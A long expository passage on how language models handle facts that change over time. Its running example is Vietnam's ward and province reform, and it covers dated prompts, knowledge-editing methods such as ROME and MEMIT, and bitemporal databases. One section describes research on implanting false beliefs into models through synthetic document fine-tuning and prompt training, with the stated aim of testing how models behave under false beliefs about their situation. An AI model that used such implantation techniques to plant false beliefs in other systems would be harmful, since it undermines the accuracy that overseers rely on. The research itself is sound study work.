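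DeepSeek also rewrote each question with the date before another model answered it. This reduced answers that gave only the old province for all six answering models. But DeepSeek added the old province to 7 of the 80 questions as if it were still correct, and accuracy on wards whose province had kept its name fell by 8 to 12 points.

All these effect sizes are uncertain. Most results come from a single run, and the 80 wards come from only 24 old provinces. Wards from the same old province share the same new one, so the 80 answers carry much less information than 80 independent ones would. Phan and Nguyen estimate that sets of this size can detect only differences of about 20 points or more. A result of 0 out of 80 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. In repeated runs, overall rates varied by up to 10 points, and adding a bland system prompt ("You are a helpful assistant") once changed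 a result by 45 points.

Chance does not easily explain GPT-6's improvement of 74 points when "as of" in the question replaced "today is" in the system prompt, but it may explain HY4's improvement of 8 points. When the comparison was repeated with six models on 300 wards from all 29 vanished provinces, each model again gave fewer old-only answers with "as of" in the question. These results cover only one reform and one language, and the questions were tidy and written from templates. The rates might be different for a customer's message that misspells the ward and omits the district.

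### Wards that should have stayed where they were

Adding a date also made some correct answers wrong. For wards whose province kept its name, a date or a mention of the reform lowered the accuracy of Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 by 18 to 21 points. The models wrongly placed some of these wards in a neighbouring province. When the question left out the old province, accuracy fell by 22 to 28 points.

For DeepSeek, GPT-6, GPT-5.5 and the larger Claude models that knew the reform, neither adding the date nor naming the reform changed accuracy by more than 3 points on wards or provinces that had kept their names. But a model that still gets these provinces right may get the wards wrong. When asked for the current ward in places where its name had not changed, Claude Sonnet 5.5 lost 22 points of accuracy with a date and 33 with the reform named. Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning on, lost 21 and 61.

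One possible reason is that people rarely write "as of" before a question unless the answer has changed, so the phrase may make the model more likely to report a change. An operator who tested only wards in Bình Dương would see the improvement and miss the damage in Lai Châu. Phan and Nguyen recommend that address services put the date in the question and also check places the reform did not change.

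### Old and new passages together

Documents can give a model both the date and the new fact, but a search may also return documents from before the change. Phan and Nguyen tested this with passages from Vietnamese Wikipedia and, where no suitable article existed, short passages they generated from the tables. Each passage was correct at the time it described.

The seven small models answered 71–98% of the questions correctly when the prompt contained only a new passage, although they had almost no information about the changed wards without it. Adding an old passage from the same kind of source raised the share of outdated answers from 2–19% to 14–30%. Writing the date above each passage reduced that share by at most 4 percentage points, so the models still often answered from the older passage.

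Five models that had learned about the reform in training gave outdated answers only 0–5% of the time when given the same mixed passages. Knowledge from training may help a model choose between documents, but these models also differed from the small ones in size or developer, so the experiment can't separate the causes.

The small models' share of outdated answers rose to 32–62% when the new information came from a Wikipedia excerpt and the old from a generated passage. Generated text is cleaner than real documents, which may make an old fact in it easier to copy than a newer one in the middle of an article. Most new passages in the test were generated, so mixed documents from real websites could lead to more outdated answers than the main results suggest.

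Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), in *When Facts Change*, studied a related setting, where retrieved text conflicts with what the model learned in training. Smaller models rarely detected the conflict, while larger ones detected it but did not act on their own judgments about whether the fact was of a kind that changes. A larger model could correctly classify the province a ward belongs to as changeable and still give the old province.

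### Changes of office

Models also default to an older period on subjects other than Vietnamese wards. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) collected 8,746 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which one person replaced another as a head of state or government, chief executive, chairperson or head coach, and tested four base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

For each change of officeholder, the researchers compared the probabilities of the old and new names after a plain question about who holds the office, and again after adding "As of" and a suitable date to the question. A case counted as a conflict if the old name was more probable after the plain question and the new name was more probable after the dated one. They excluded cases in which the new name remained very improbable even with the date, because the model might never have learned it. Conflicts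 made up 4.1% to 10.3% of the remaining cases, depending on the model.

In those conflicts, putting just "In" and the date before the plain question made the new name more probable 61–81% of the time. Instructing the model to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact, but not giving it the date, worked in only 15–42% of cases.

Hossain and colleagues also copied activations from the last token of the dated question into the plain question. At the most effective layer, this switched the preference to the new name in 72–85% of conflicts. The same weights could therefore contain both the old and new answers, while the activations determine which one the model prefers.

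Both success rates come from cases the researchers selected because a dated question worked. They show that the effect usually holds when the wording changes and can pass through activations at a single layer, but not that a date would correct 61–81% of all outdated answers. The measurements also compare two candidate names. When the base models generated text freely, they often didn't name anyone, and none of the methods consistently produced the new officeholder.

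Another experiment added the average difference between activations for dated and plain questions. This switched the preference in 29–62% of the conflicts, compared with 18–31% for a random direction of the same size. The date direction therefore had more effect than a random one, but many of these preferences were evidently weak enough for a random one to reverse.

An operator might want to add the date only when a model is about to use an outdated fact. Hossain and colleagues trained a detector on models' activations to find these cases. Its AUROC was 0.47–0.66 (guessing gives 0.5), and at the threshold they reported, it caught only 3–23% of them. Without a better detector, the operator has to add the date to many more prompts, including questions about facts that haven't changed.

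### Pretending to have an earlier cutoff

Researchers sometimes want a model to ignore what it has learned about events after a certain date. If they test its forecasts on share prices from 2015, for example, it may reproduce the prices from its training data. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, instructed models to answer as if their training had ended on an earlier date.

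The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time for direct questions about facts that had changed, and 70% for words with new meanings, such as "TikTok", which once meant the sound of a clock. It worked only 19.2% of the time for questions about the consequences of a later event. One asks what year the Tokyo Olympics took place, with a cutoff in 2018. To answer 2020, the scheduled year, instead of 2021, the model has to disregard both the pandemic, which the question doesn't mention, and the postponement it caused.

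The 19.2% is an average for three models without reasoning. Two models with reasoning did much better on the same questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70–72% of the time and OpenAI's o3 48–53%. Results also depend on which questions are used. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) kept only questions that all its models could answer correctly without a cutoff. GPT-4o then succeeded 56.7% of the time with one of the original instructions, compared with 14.4% in the study by Gao and colleagues.

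A likely reason is that both studies count a success only when the cutoff changes the model's answer. If a model already thinks the Olympics took place in 2020, its answer stays the same and is counted as a failure. The low figure therefore probably includes cases where the model didn't know what happened as well as cases where it couldn't set later events aside.

Asai and colleagues tried adding a step before the answer. The table shows how often the cutoff changed the answer to questions about consequences.

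| Model | Instruction alone | "Think step by step" | Restate the cutoff first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.4% | 41.6% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.7% | 28.6% | 77.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 68.3% | 67.4% | 77.6% |

A short statement of the cutoff helped all three models. Asai and colleagues suspect that step-by-step thinking hurts because it brings up events from after the cutoff, which the model then uses. This seems to conflict with the good results of DeepSeek-R1 and o3, but reasoning may work differently in those models, which developers trained to reason, than in GPT-4o and Llama, which were only instructed to.

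They also asked Llama whether certain historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs set at varying times before each event. With the basic instruction, the model correctly denied the event 67.3% of the time when the cutoff was in the same year as the event, and 74.9% when it was nine years earlier. The model had correctly dated all of these events beforehand, so the errors did not come from confusion about the dates.

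### When the date should make no difference

Most questions have the same answer whatever the date. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested whether a date in the system prompt still affects how models answer them. They ran nine models on the same tests for every date in 2024, changing only the date.

A model's scores on its best and worst dates differed by up to 6 points on multiple-choice questions (2.5 on average) and up to 14 points on school mathematics problems (7.8 on average). Comparing the extremes of a whole year gives larger differences than comparing two ordinary days, but the order of the top-ranked models could change even between consecutive days.

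No date raised scores across models in general. When a date put one model's score on a test above its yearly average, another model's score on the same test was about as likely to be below its own average as above it. The answers that changed with the date were mostly ones that already had a low probability. In the smaller Llama model, the chosen answer had an average probability of 42% on questions where the date changed the answer and 84% on the rest.

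*The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) reports that changing the prompt from one plausible date to another typically switched 6.6% of answers between right and wrong. The overall score moved by only about 2 points because the gains and losses largely cancelled out. Moving the date by a single day switched 4.3% of answers, about as many as processing the questions in batches of a different size.

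These changes do not mean that a model has reasoned about time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that rewording the system prompt changed one model's accuracy by about as much as changing the date did, and that changing the user's location had a similar effect in a preliminary test. Almost any small change to the text can change an answer when the model rated two options almost equally. A few of the delivery assistant's answers may therefore change at midnight even when no fact has, and an engineer comparing Tuesday's answers with Monday's could mistake this for an update.

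A prompt may contain the date even if no one on the engineer's team put it there. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used Qwen3 through a company that provides access to many models. Qwen3's default chat template contains no date and they left the system prompt empty, but the model still gave the correct date, so the provider had evidently inserted it. None of the 11 evaluation programs that Zahran and colleagues examined kept the date constant by default, so a team that repeats a test next month may be using a different prompt without realizing it.

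### Why the default is an earlier period

The simplest explanation for why a model defaults to the period before the reform is that the old map appears in far more of the training text. Hossain and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In three of their four models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021, fairly close to the end of training. Llama-3.1-8B, which has a later cutoff, also had many conflicts for 2022 to 2024. But neither they nor Phan and Nguyen counted how often each answer occurred in the training data.

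A larger amount of old text could explain a model's default answer, but not why Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 switched provinces depending on whether the question mentioned an abolished district. The wording of the question fits their behaviour better. The effect of "currently" also supports this explanation. In questions without the old province, the word worked as well as a date for these two models and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with the new province first in 92–100% of answers. The models apparently needed to know only that the question was about the present, not what the date was.

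Phan and Nguyen tested whether putting a meaningless phrase in front of the question would have the same effect. It made little difference when the old province was left out, but when the full old address was given, the share of Opus 5.5's answers that put the new province first rose from 65% to 92%. Some of the apparent effect of time therefore comes from sensitivity to wording.

Phan and Nguyen suggest another reason why the date's position matters. A date in the system prompt may only establish when the conversation takes place, while "as of" in the question also specifies which period the answer should describe. A model can therefore have the right date in its system prompt and still interpret a question with an old address as being about the old map. Similarly, van Adrichem and colleagues could change the year a model stated without changing the verb tenses it used.

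A date given as background still influences a model's answers, including its answers to mathematics problems. In some models, it also determined which province they gave. On questions containing the full old address, Claude Opus 5.5 gave only the old province 6% of the time with no date in the system prompt, and at least 80% of the time when the system prompt said it was 1 January 2025. Most other models gave the old province almost every time without a date, so an earlier date could not noticeably raise that rate.

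More than one of these explanations could be true, and the mix probably varies between models. DeepSeek tends to give the old province even when the address uses a new ward name, which suggests that the amount of old text matters, while Opus 5.5's answers depend much more on how the customer writes the address. A better test of the first explanation would use a model with public training data, such as OLMo2, and facts that changed before its cutoff. Researchers could then count how often the old and new answers appear in the data and check whether the model's default changes for facts where the new answer is more common.

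## Changing a fact in a model's weights

An operator who relies on a date in the prompt has to supply it every time, and even then many models still give the old province. Developers use knowledge editing to try to change the model's default answer by altering its weights. If they could edit the weights so that the assistant gave Thuận Giao's province as Ho Chi Minh City instead of Bình Dương, it would answer correctly without a date. Current methods can change one chosen fact, or even thousands, but they are much less reliable at changing other facts that depend on the edited ones.

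### Finding where a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME, short for rank-one model editing. They first needed to know which activations a model uses to recall a fact. Their procedure, *causal tracing*, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should end in "Seattle":

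1. In the first run, the researchers save all the activations.
2. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less probable.
3. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one saved activation, at one token in one layer.

If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, the restored activation contained information that helped produce the answer. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points.

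Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. At the last token of the name, the feed-forward modules accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers convert a vector that identifies the subject into one that represents what the model has learned about it. Later layers select the information needed to complete the prompt.

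*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) cites earlier work in which edits did not always work best in the places that tracing identified. In GPT-2 XL, though, ROME's edits did work best where tracing pointed, in the middle layers and at the last token of the name.

### Rewriting one association

ROME treats one weight matrix *W* in a feed-forward module as a lookup table. The module multiplies *W* by an input vector, the *key*, to get an output vector, the *value*. An edit has three steps:

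1. Find the subject's key, *k*₁. The program runs the model on 50 short random texts followed by the subject's name and averages the vectors that reach *W* at the last token.
2. Find a new value, *v*₁, that makes the new answer probable when it replaces the module's output. A penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
3. Change *W* so that it turns *k*₁ into *v*₁.

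The formula for the last step is

new *W* = *W* + (*v*₁ − *Wk*₁)(*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ*k*₁)

where *C* records which keys commonly occur, estimated from Wikipedia text. The change to *W* is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, which mathematicians call a matrix of rank one.

Multiplying the new matrix by *k*₁ gives exactly *v*₁, because the denominator cancels. For any other key *k*, the output becomes

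*Wk* + *s* × (*v*₁ − *Wk*₁), where *s* = (*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ*k* / ((*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ*k*₁)

The number *s* measures how much the two keys overlap. It is 1 for the edited subject and 0 for a subject whose key doesn't overlap with the edited subject's key. If *s* is 0.1, a subject's value shifts a tenth as much as the edited subject's. This change disturbs the other stored values less than any other change that would turn *k*₁ into *v*₁.

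Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting thousands of false facts, one at a time. After the edits to GPT-2 XL, the false answer was more probable than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edits.

However, an edit works in only one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits because they have different subjects and therefore different keys.

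The random texts in the first step create another problem in the Vietnamese reform example. They help the edit work whatever comes before the subject's name, presumably including "In March 2025". An edit to Thuận Giao's province would then change the answer for March as well. ROME therefore performs a revision even when an update is needed.

### Ten thousand edits at once

ROME edits one fact at a time, but the table of old and new wards has 10,566 rows. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which extends ROME to large batches of edits and spreads each edit over several layers.

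In GPT-J, which has six billion weights, MEMIT changes layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it first finds the activation that layer 8 would have to produce for the model to give the new answer. Starting from layer 3, it then spreads the required change across the layers. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, layer 5 a quarter of what is missing after that, and so on until layer 8 supplies the remainder. MEMIT recalculates the activations after each layer because changing one layer alters the input to the next.

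Within a layer, the change to the weight matrix is

Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

*K*₁ contains the keys of all the edited subjects, *R* contains the required change to each key's value, and *C*₀ represents the old keys. If a layer had one edit and each key were a single number *k*, the layer would make a fraction *k*²/(*C*₀ + *k*²) of the change. Making *C*₀ larger protects old facts but stores new ones less accurately. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that ROME requires the new value to be exactly right, whereas MEMIT accepts small errors in both old and new values and minimizes the total squared error.

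After 10,000 edits with true facts, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and 89.7% of the time when the question was reworded. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 successive edits with ROME, the model got only 21.0% of the edited facts and 0.9% of the unrelated facts right.

MEMIT can therefore handle a list about as long as the reform's, but it doesn't accept two answers for the same subject and relation. A list that paired each old ward with its successors would break this rule for all 441 divided wards.

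Later reforms would require more edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J repeatedly, one fact at a time, and found that the edits increasingly affected neighbouring facts. Editing with MEMIT erased about a third as many earlier edits as editing with ROME did.

### When somebody moves abroad

Suppose Linh, a well-known pianist born in Huế, moves from Vietnam to Germany, and a developer uses ROME to change her country of residence in a model's weights. Her time zone and tax authority should change too, but her birthplace should not.

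According to Meng and colleagues, a model retrieves the fact that Germany uses Central European Time while it processes the word "Germany". The question "What time zone does Linh live in?" doesn't contain that word, so the model may instead answer from something it learned about Linh directly, such as an interview that mentioned Vietnamese time. ROME's objective contains only the new answer and the penalty on "Linh is a", so nothing in the edit connects her time zone to her country. A later layer might link the new country to the right time zone, but the method doesn't ensure this.

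The edit is even less likely to affect facts stored under another name. If Linh founded a music festival, the question "In which country does the festival's founder live?" contains the festival's name but not hers. The key is different, so *s* may be close to 0. A low *s* is also what protects unrelated subjects from the edit.

Her birthplace has the opposite problem, and the edited model may well answer "Germany" when asked "Where was Linh born?" That question ends up using the same key as the question about her residence, so the model retrieves the new value for both. The penalty protects her birthplace only indirectly.

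A single edit recording that Bình Dương merged into Ho Chi Minh City would fail in the same way as in the festival example. The edit would change the value for "Bình Dương", but a question about Thuận Giao uses the key for "Thuận Giao". Ordinary training left a similar gap in GPT-6, which could state the mergers but still placed most wards in the old provinces.

Edits sometimes affect related statements. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he worked with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. These statements fit the new field, but they are guesses, and no one had given the model any facts to derive them from.

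### Testing the consequences of an edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test called RippleEdits to measure this. For each edit, they changed one fact from the public database Wikidata and used handwritten rules to work out which others should change. They counted only successful edits, and only questions that the model could answer correctly beforehand, to exclude wrong answers caused by gaps in what it already knew.

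The table applies four of the six categories to Linh and shows the percentage of answers GPT-2 XL got right in each category after real edits.

| Category | Question about Linh | Should it change? | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Which continent does she live on? | Yes | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Compositionality I | What is her time zone, or her tax authority? | Yes | 37.9 | 35.3 |
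| Compositionality II | Where does the festival's founder live? | Yes | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Relation specificity | Where was she born? | No | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The results in the last row are as bad as the others. Facts about the edited subject that should have stayed the same often changed. This fits the explanation that they share a key. The fifth category tests other names for the same subject, and every method scored at least 86.8% accuracy on every model. The sixth checks that adding one item to a list, such as a new award, doesn't remove the older ones.

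Editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% across all the categories, depending on the model. Popular subjects were harder to edit. ROME's score for logical generalization in GPT-J was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5% for popular ones, which have many more facts connected to them.

Many ROME edits to the LLaMA model evidently caused damage as well as failing to spread. If separate storage were the only problem, failed answers should usually repeat the old fact, but only 20.5% did in a sample of 200 failures. The model avoided answering in 45% and gave a different wrong answer in 34.5%. Some of the failures could not have repeated the old answer because it was still correct.

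Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights. Cohen and colleagues stated the fact in a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before each question, and this improved on ROME by 29 points for LLaMA and by more than 10 for GPT-NeoX. In Linh's case, the prompt would then contain the word "Germany". Zhong and colleagues tested longer chains of facts in *MQuAKE* (2023), using questions that require two to four steps. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), which adds worked examples of step-by-step reasoning to the prompt, editing methods generally do worse as the number of steps increases.

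These results come from old models, but newer editing methods still often fail to update the facts that follow from an edit. AlphaEdit restricts each edit to directions in the weights that hardly affect existing facts. *SUIT* (2025) compared it with MEMIT and its own new method on 100 edits to popular subjects. AlphaEdit kept 59.7% of the subjects' other facts correct, compared with 22.0% for MEMIT, but scored only 21.0% on logical generalization, compared with 18.8% for MEMIT and 25.7% for the new method. All three scored 0 on questions like the one about the festival's founder.

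These differences may be less clear than they look. MEMIT got only 13.1% right even for other names of the same subject, so its edits seem to have failed more generally in this experiment. RippleEdits also drops edits that didn't succeed, so the methods may have been scored on different facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that between 18 and 99 of 100 edits remained, depending on the model and method, and warned against comparing the scores directly.

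Some researchers instead try to produce the consequences deliberately. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to extend an edit to connected facts, much as the successor-state axiom does for a ward's province. *PropMEND* (2025) trains a second network to produce weight changes that extend an edit to its consequences. The paper also notes that models can answer some test questions by copying from the edited fact, so a correct answer doesn't always show that the model inferred anything.

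### What a rational model would believe

Working out the consequences was easy in Linh's case because Germany has a single time zone. If she had moved to Canada, which has several, the edit wouldn't have determined her time zone. If the developer had entered only "Linh no longer lives in Vietnam", the edit wouldn't have determined her country either. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, list twelve problems of this kind and argue that researchers often cannot say what an edited model should answer.

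One of their examples is the new fact that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both something else, and no accepted theory determines how probable each should be. The conclusions someone draws from a new fact also depend on their background beliefs. Someone who thinks Linh has moved for a six-month residency will draw different conclusions about her taxes from someone who thinks she has emigrated.

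An edit usually comes without the context a person would use to interpret it. For example, "Linh lives in Germany" could be a correction or news of a move. The edit also has no source, so a model cannot judge its reliability as it might for a rumour or an official notice.

Hase and colleagues also question whether a language model has beliefs to edit. A model learns from text by many authors and may imitate different ones in different contexts, so an edit might change what it writes when it imitates one author but not another. Learning to predict text also gives a model no obvious practice in revising beliefs when the world changes.

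Some of these objections have replies. Fine-tuning for truthful answers pushes a model towards one fairly consistent view. Hase and colleagues also acknowledge research in which models learned more from sources that had proved reliable, which looks like a basic form of rational revision. Others would treat a model as a database and make its developers responsible for consistency. That seems reasonable for the delivery assistant, because the official tables list the correct answers for most wards. The problems of definition matter much more for changes whose consequences nobody has listed.

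To get a precise standard, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world. They trained a model with 83 million weights on sentences about people and places from Wikidata, in which some facts made others more likely. For example, a person's school affected their probable occupation:

*P*(occupation) = Σ *P*(occupation | school) × *P*(school), summed over all schools

Suppose 60% of people who attended school B are politicians, and nobody from Grace's other possible schools is. If an edit raises the probability that Grace attended B from almost 0 to 0.95, the probability that she is a politician should rise to 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%. A program that counted the sentences and applied this formula supplied the correct answer after each edit. The AGM postulates could not have supplied it, because they treat a belief as either held or not held.

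The researchers edited the model by fine-tuning a small part of its weights. The edited model gave the new fact correctly every time, and its answers about other subjects hardly changed. But when the edit should have changed the answer to a dependent question, such as the person's occupation, accuracy fell from 97% before the edit to 1% after it. The model had memorized both facts and kept giving the old occupation.

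The 1% partly reflects the rules of that world, where a person's school alone determines how likely each occupation is. In real life, someone who had read many times that Grace was a film producer would be right to keep believing it after learning she went to a different school. Hase and colleagues also acknowledge that their model lacked basic logical abilities that larger models have. The result still clearly shows that a model can learn an edited fact perfectly without using it to derive another.

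### Training on documents from a changed world

Developers can also add a new fact by fine-tuning on text about it. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compared fine-tuning on invented facts with putting the same facts in the prompt. The models sometimes generalized better from the prompt. Generalization from fine-tuning improved when the training data also included inferences a model had drawn from the facts when they were in its prompt.

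In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, developers train a model on thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents, written by another model, in which the new fact is true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with AlphaEdit and with prompts written to be as convincing as possible. The experiments mostly used Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false facts, such as that people bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

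They began each fact with a description several paragraphs long of a world in which it was true. This answers part of the objection about missing context. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, for example, the description could specify whether a year would still be the same length. Peng and colleagues had proposed the related idea of editing a model with an event instead of an isolated fact in 2024. A description of the Vietnamese reform could include its date, the list of mergers and the rule that old documents remain valid.

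For each fact, the researchers trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, then tested how deeply the training had embedded it. Some tests required the model to use the fact without being asked about it, such as when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Others pressured the model to abandon the fact. In one, the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the fact over four turns.

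Models trained on the documents used the fact in indirect tasks and usually kept to it when challenged. Prompted models also used the fact widely but often gave it up when challenged. AlphaEdit did badly throughout, although the comparison may have put it at a disadvantage because the researchers had to break each long description into many single-sentence edits. The difference in how models respond to challenges would matter to a delivery company, because a customer who insists that Thuận Giao is in Bình Dương might talk a prompted assistant out of the right answer more easily than a trained one.

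Plausibility made a large difference. The model trained to accept a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but recognized it as an error when asked to criticize a text. Slocum and colleagues also looked for a pattern in the activations that separated implanted falsehoods from what the model had learned normally. They found one for most of the falsehoods, but not for any of the invented events dated after the training cutoff or for three of the five dated before it.

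This is encouraging for teaching a model about the reform, which is plausible and falls after many models' cutoffs. But most of the implanted facts were meant to replace another answer completely, and the tests counted that answer as a failure, so they don't show whether a model would still give Bình Dương as the answer for March 2025.

Each new fact also needs its own documents and training run. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training one model to accept any fact in a marked part of the prompt. They wanted to test how models behave when they hold a false belief about their situation. The training documents covered up to 10,000 invented facts, and each document came after a statement of the fact it covered. They then used the marked part of the prompt to state facts that the model had never seen.

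On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B acted on the new fact without mentioning its source in 9% of answers. That share rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The marked part of the prompt comes close to a learned context index, because editing its text changes the model's answers on related subjects without changing the weights.

The original model's 9% understates how well an ordinary prompt would work for a delivery company. Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer as a failure if it cited the prompt as its source, and the original model nearly always did this when it used the fact. A customer would hardly mind reading "according to the current records". The trained model was weaker than one trained on a single fact when users challenged it. It also did worse with events after its cutoff, which updates most often concern, because it tended to attribute them to the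 prompt.

### The same answer with different evidence behind it

A model that gives the right answer today may need to change it again, as when Bắc Ninh later changed from a province to a centrally run city. It would be a problem if the model changed its answer at the first contradictory message, or if no later evidence could change it.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, separated what a model predicts from how much new evidence it takes to move the prediction. They used a coin with an unknown chance of landing heads. An ideal observer who starts with no preference and sees *k* heads in *n* tosses should give the next head a probability of

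(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

One head in two tosses gives 2/4, and 20 heads in 40 give 21/42, so both predictions are 0.5. If the next toss is heads, the first rises to 3/5, or 0.6, and the second only to 22/43, or about 0.51.

The researchers gave models 64 tosses, either as a full sequence or as a summary of the counts, which an ideal observer would treat as the same evidence. They then picked cases where a model's estimates from the two formats were almost equal and added the same 16 new tosses to both. In four of six models, the estimate from the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one from the sequence. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate from the sequence moved 2.5 times as far as the one from the summary. In Qwen3-32B, both moved by about the same amount.

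Across nine models with 8 to 397 billion weights, the 64 tosses had as much influence as 20 to 53 new tosses when the model was given the sequence, and as much as 9 to 151 when it was given the summary. The correct figure is 64, and larger models came no closer to it. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote down the counts, the figure was between 58 and 67 for both the sequence and the summary. Li and colleagues conclude that the models reconstruct the amount of evidence behind an answer by rereading the text, and don't store that amount.

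They also changed some predictions by altering activations directly, with no text to support the change. In the two smallest models, 16 new tosses removed most of the altered prediction, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. In Qwen3.8-27B, the altered prediction persisted about as well as one based on real tosses.

Li and colleagues didn't test models with edited or fine-tuned weights, so their numbers don't measure how firmly such a model would hold to a new province. But the numbers do show why checking the answer right after an edit isn't enough. Li and colleagues suggest fine-tuning two models to give the same prediction, one on examples of evidence and the other on the answer alone, and then showing both the same contrary evidence. After editing an address, a developer could show the model a reliable notice of a further change and, separately, an outdated web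 page. The model should change its answer only in response to the notice.

### When a change spreads too far

A ROME edit can have unwanted effects on other subjects, because its formula gives part of the new value to any subject whose key overlaps with the edited subject's. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise attributes side effects mainly to correlations between a model's internal representations, which may not match the connections people see between facts.

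The effects of training on documents can spread even further. Slocum and colleagues' models brought up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions when the training data lacked the ordinary web pages and a marker before each synthetic document. Sutradhar and Roger found that training on a single false fact also made models worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a river that doesn't exist. Their model that took its facts from the prompt kept most of this ability.

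In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on archaic names for birds, and the models then answered questions on many other subjects as if they were in the nineteenth century. This suggests that the models didn't store their facts about birds separately from everything else. A model can account for the old names by shifting towards the period when people used them, and that shift affects many other answers.

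This suggests that models may learn something like a context index without anyone designing one. The index is probably loose, since editing the year that OLMo2 stated did not change its verb tenses, and An and colleagues' directions for historical eras mixed knowledge with style. Archaic bird names mostly occur in old books, so training on them may simply have made everything typical of those books more likely, including their style, assumptions and inventions.

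Even if such an index were reliable, it would be easier to move backward than forward, because a model's training data includes plenty of nineteenth-century text but nothing from after the training cutoff. Developers might also move it backward by accident. If a company fine-tuned its assistant on old delivery forms so that it could read old addresses, the assistant might also become more likely to answer other questions as if the reform had not happened. This is a guess based on a finding about birds, but the company could check it by asking the assistant about other subjects before and after the fine-tuning.

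## Keeping changeable facts outside the model

An operator can avoid editing the model's weights by keeping changeable facts in a database. Each time a customer asks a question, a program looks up the facts that apply. The table of dated rows for Thuận Giao is a small version of such a database. Once clerks start entering rows late or making mistakes, the company also needs to know when they entered each row.

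### When a fact held and when somebody recorded it

Database researchers distinguish *valid time*, the period in which a fact is true in the world, from *transaction time*, the period in which the database contains it. A database that records both is *bitemporal*. According to *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), Snodgrass and Ahn formalized the distinction in 1985, and the SQL standard has included features for it since 2011. Most applications still make little use of these features, according to *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026).

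Suppose a clerk enters Thuận Giao's transfer on 3 July 2025, two days late. The store then contains three rows:

| Province | True from | True until | Recorded | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bình Dương | (earlier) | (open) | 2023 | 3 July 2025 |
| Bình Dương | (earlier) | 30 June 2025 | 3 July 2025 | |
| Ho Chi Minh City | 1 July 2025 | (open) | 3 July 2025 | |

Ordinary lookups skip the withdrawn row, but it stays in the store. If a customer complains about a label from 2 July, an engineer can look up what the store contained that day, find Bình Dương, and see that the printer worked correctly with an outdated record. Without transaction times, the store would show only that Thuận Giao was in Ho Chi Minh City on 2 July, and the engineer might look for a fault in the printer.

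The two times also let a store represent belief revision and belief update differently. The transfer is an update, so the clerk enters the date the old fact stopped being true and keeps the record that it was true until then. If a ward code was wrong from the start, correcting it is a revision. The clerk withdraws the row and enters the right code for the whole period, including the past.

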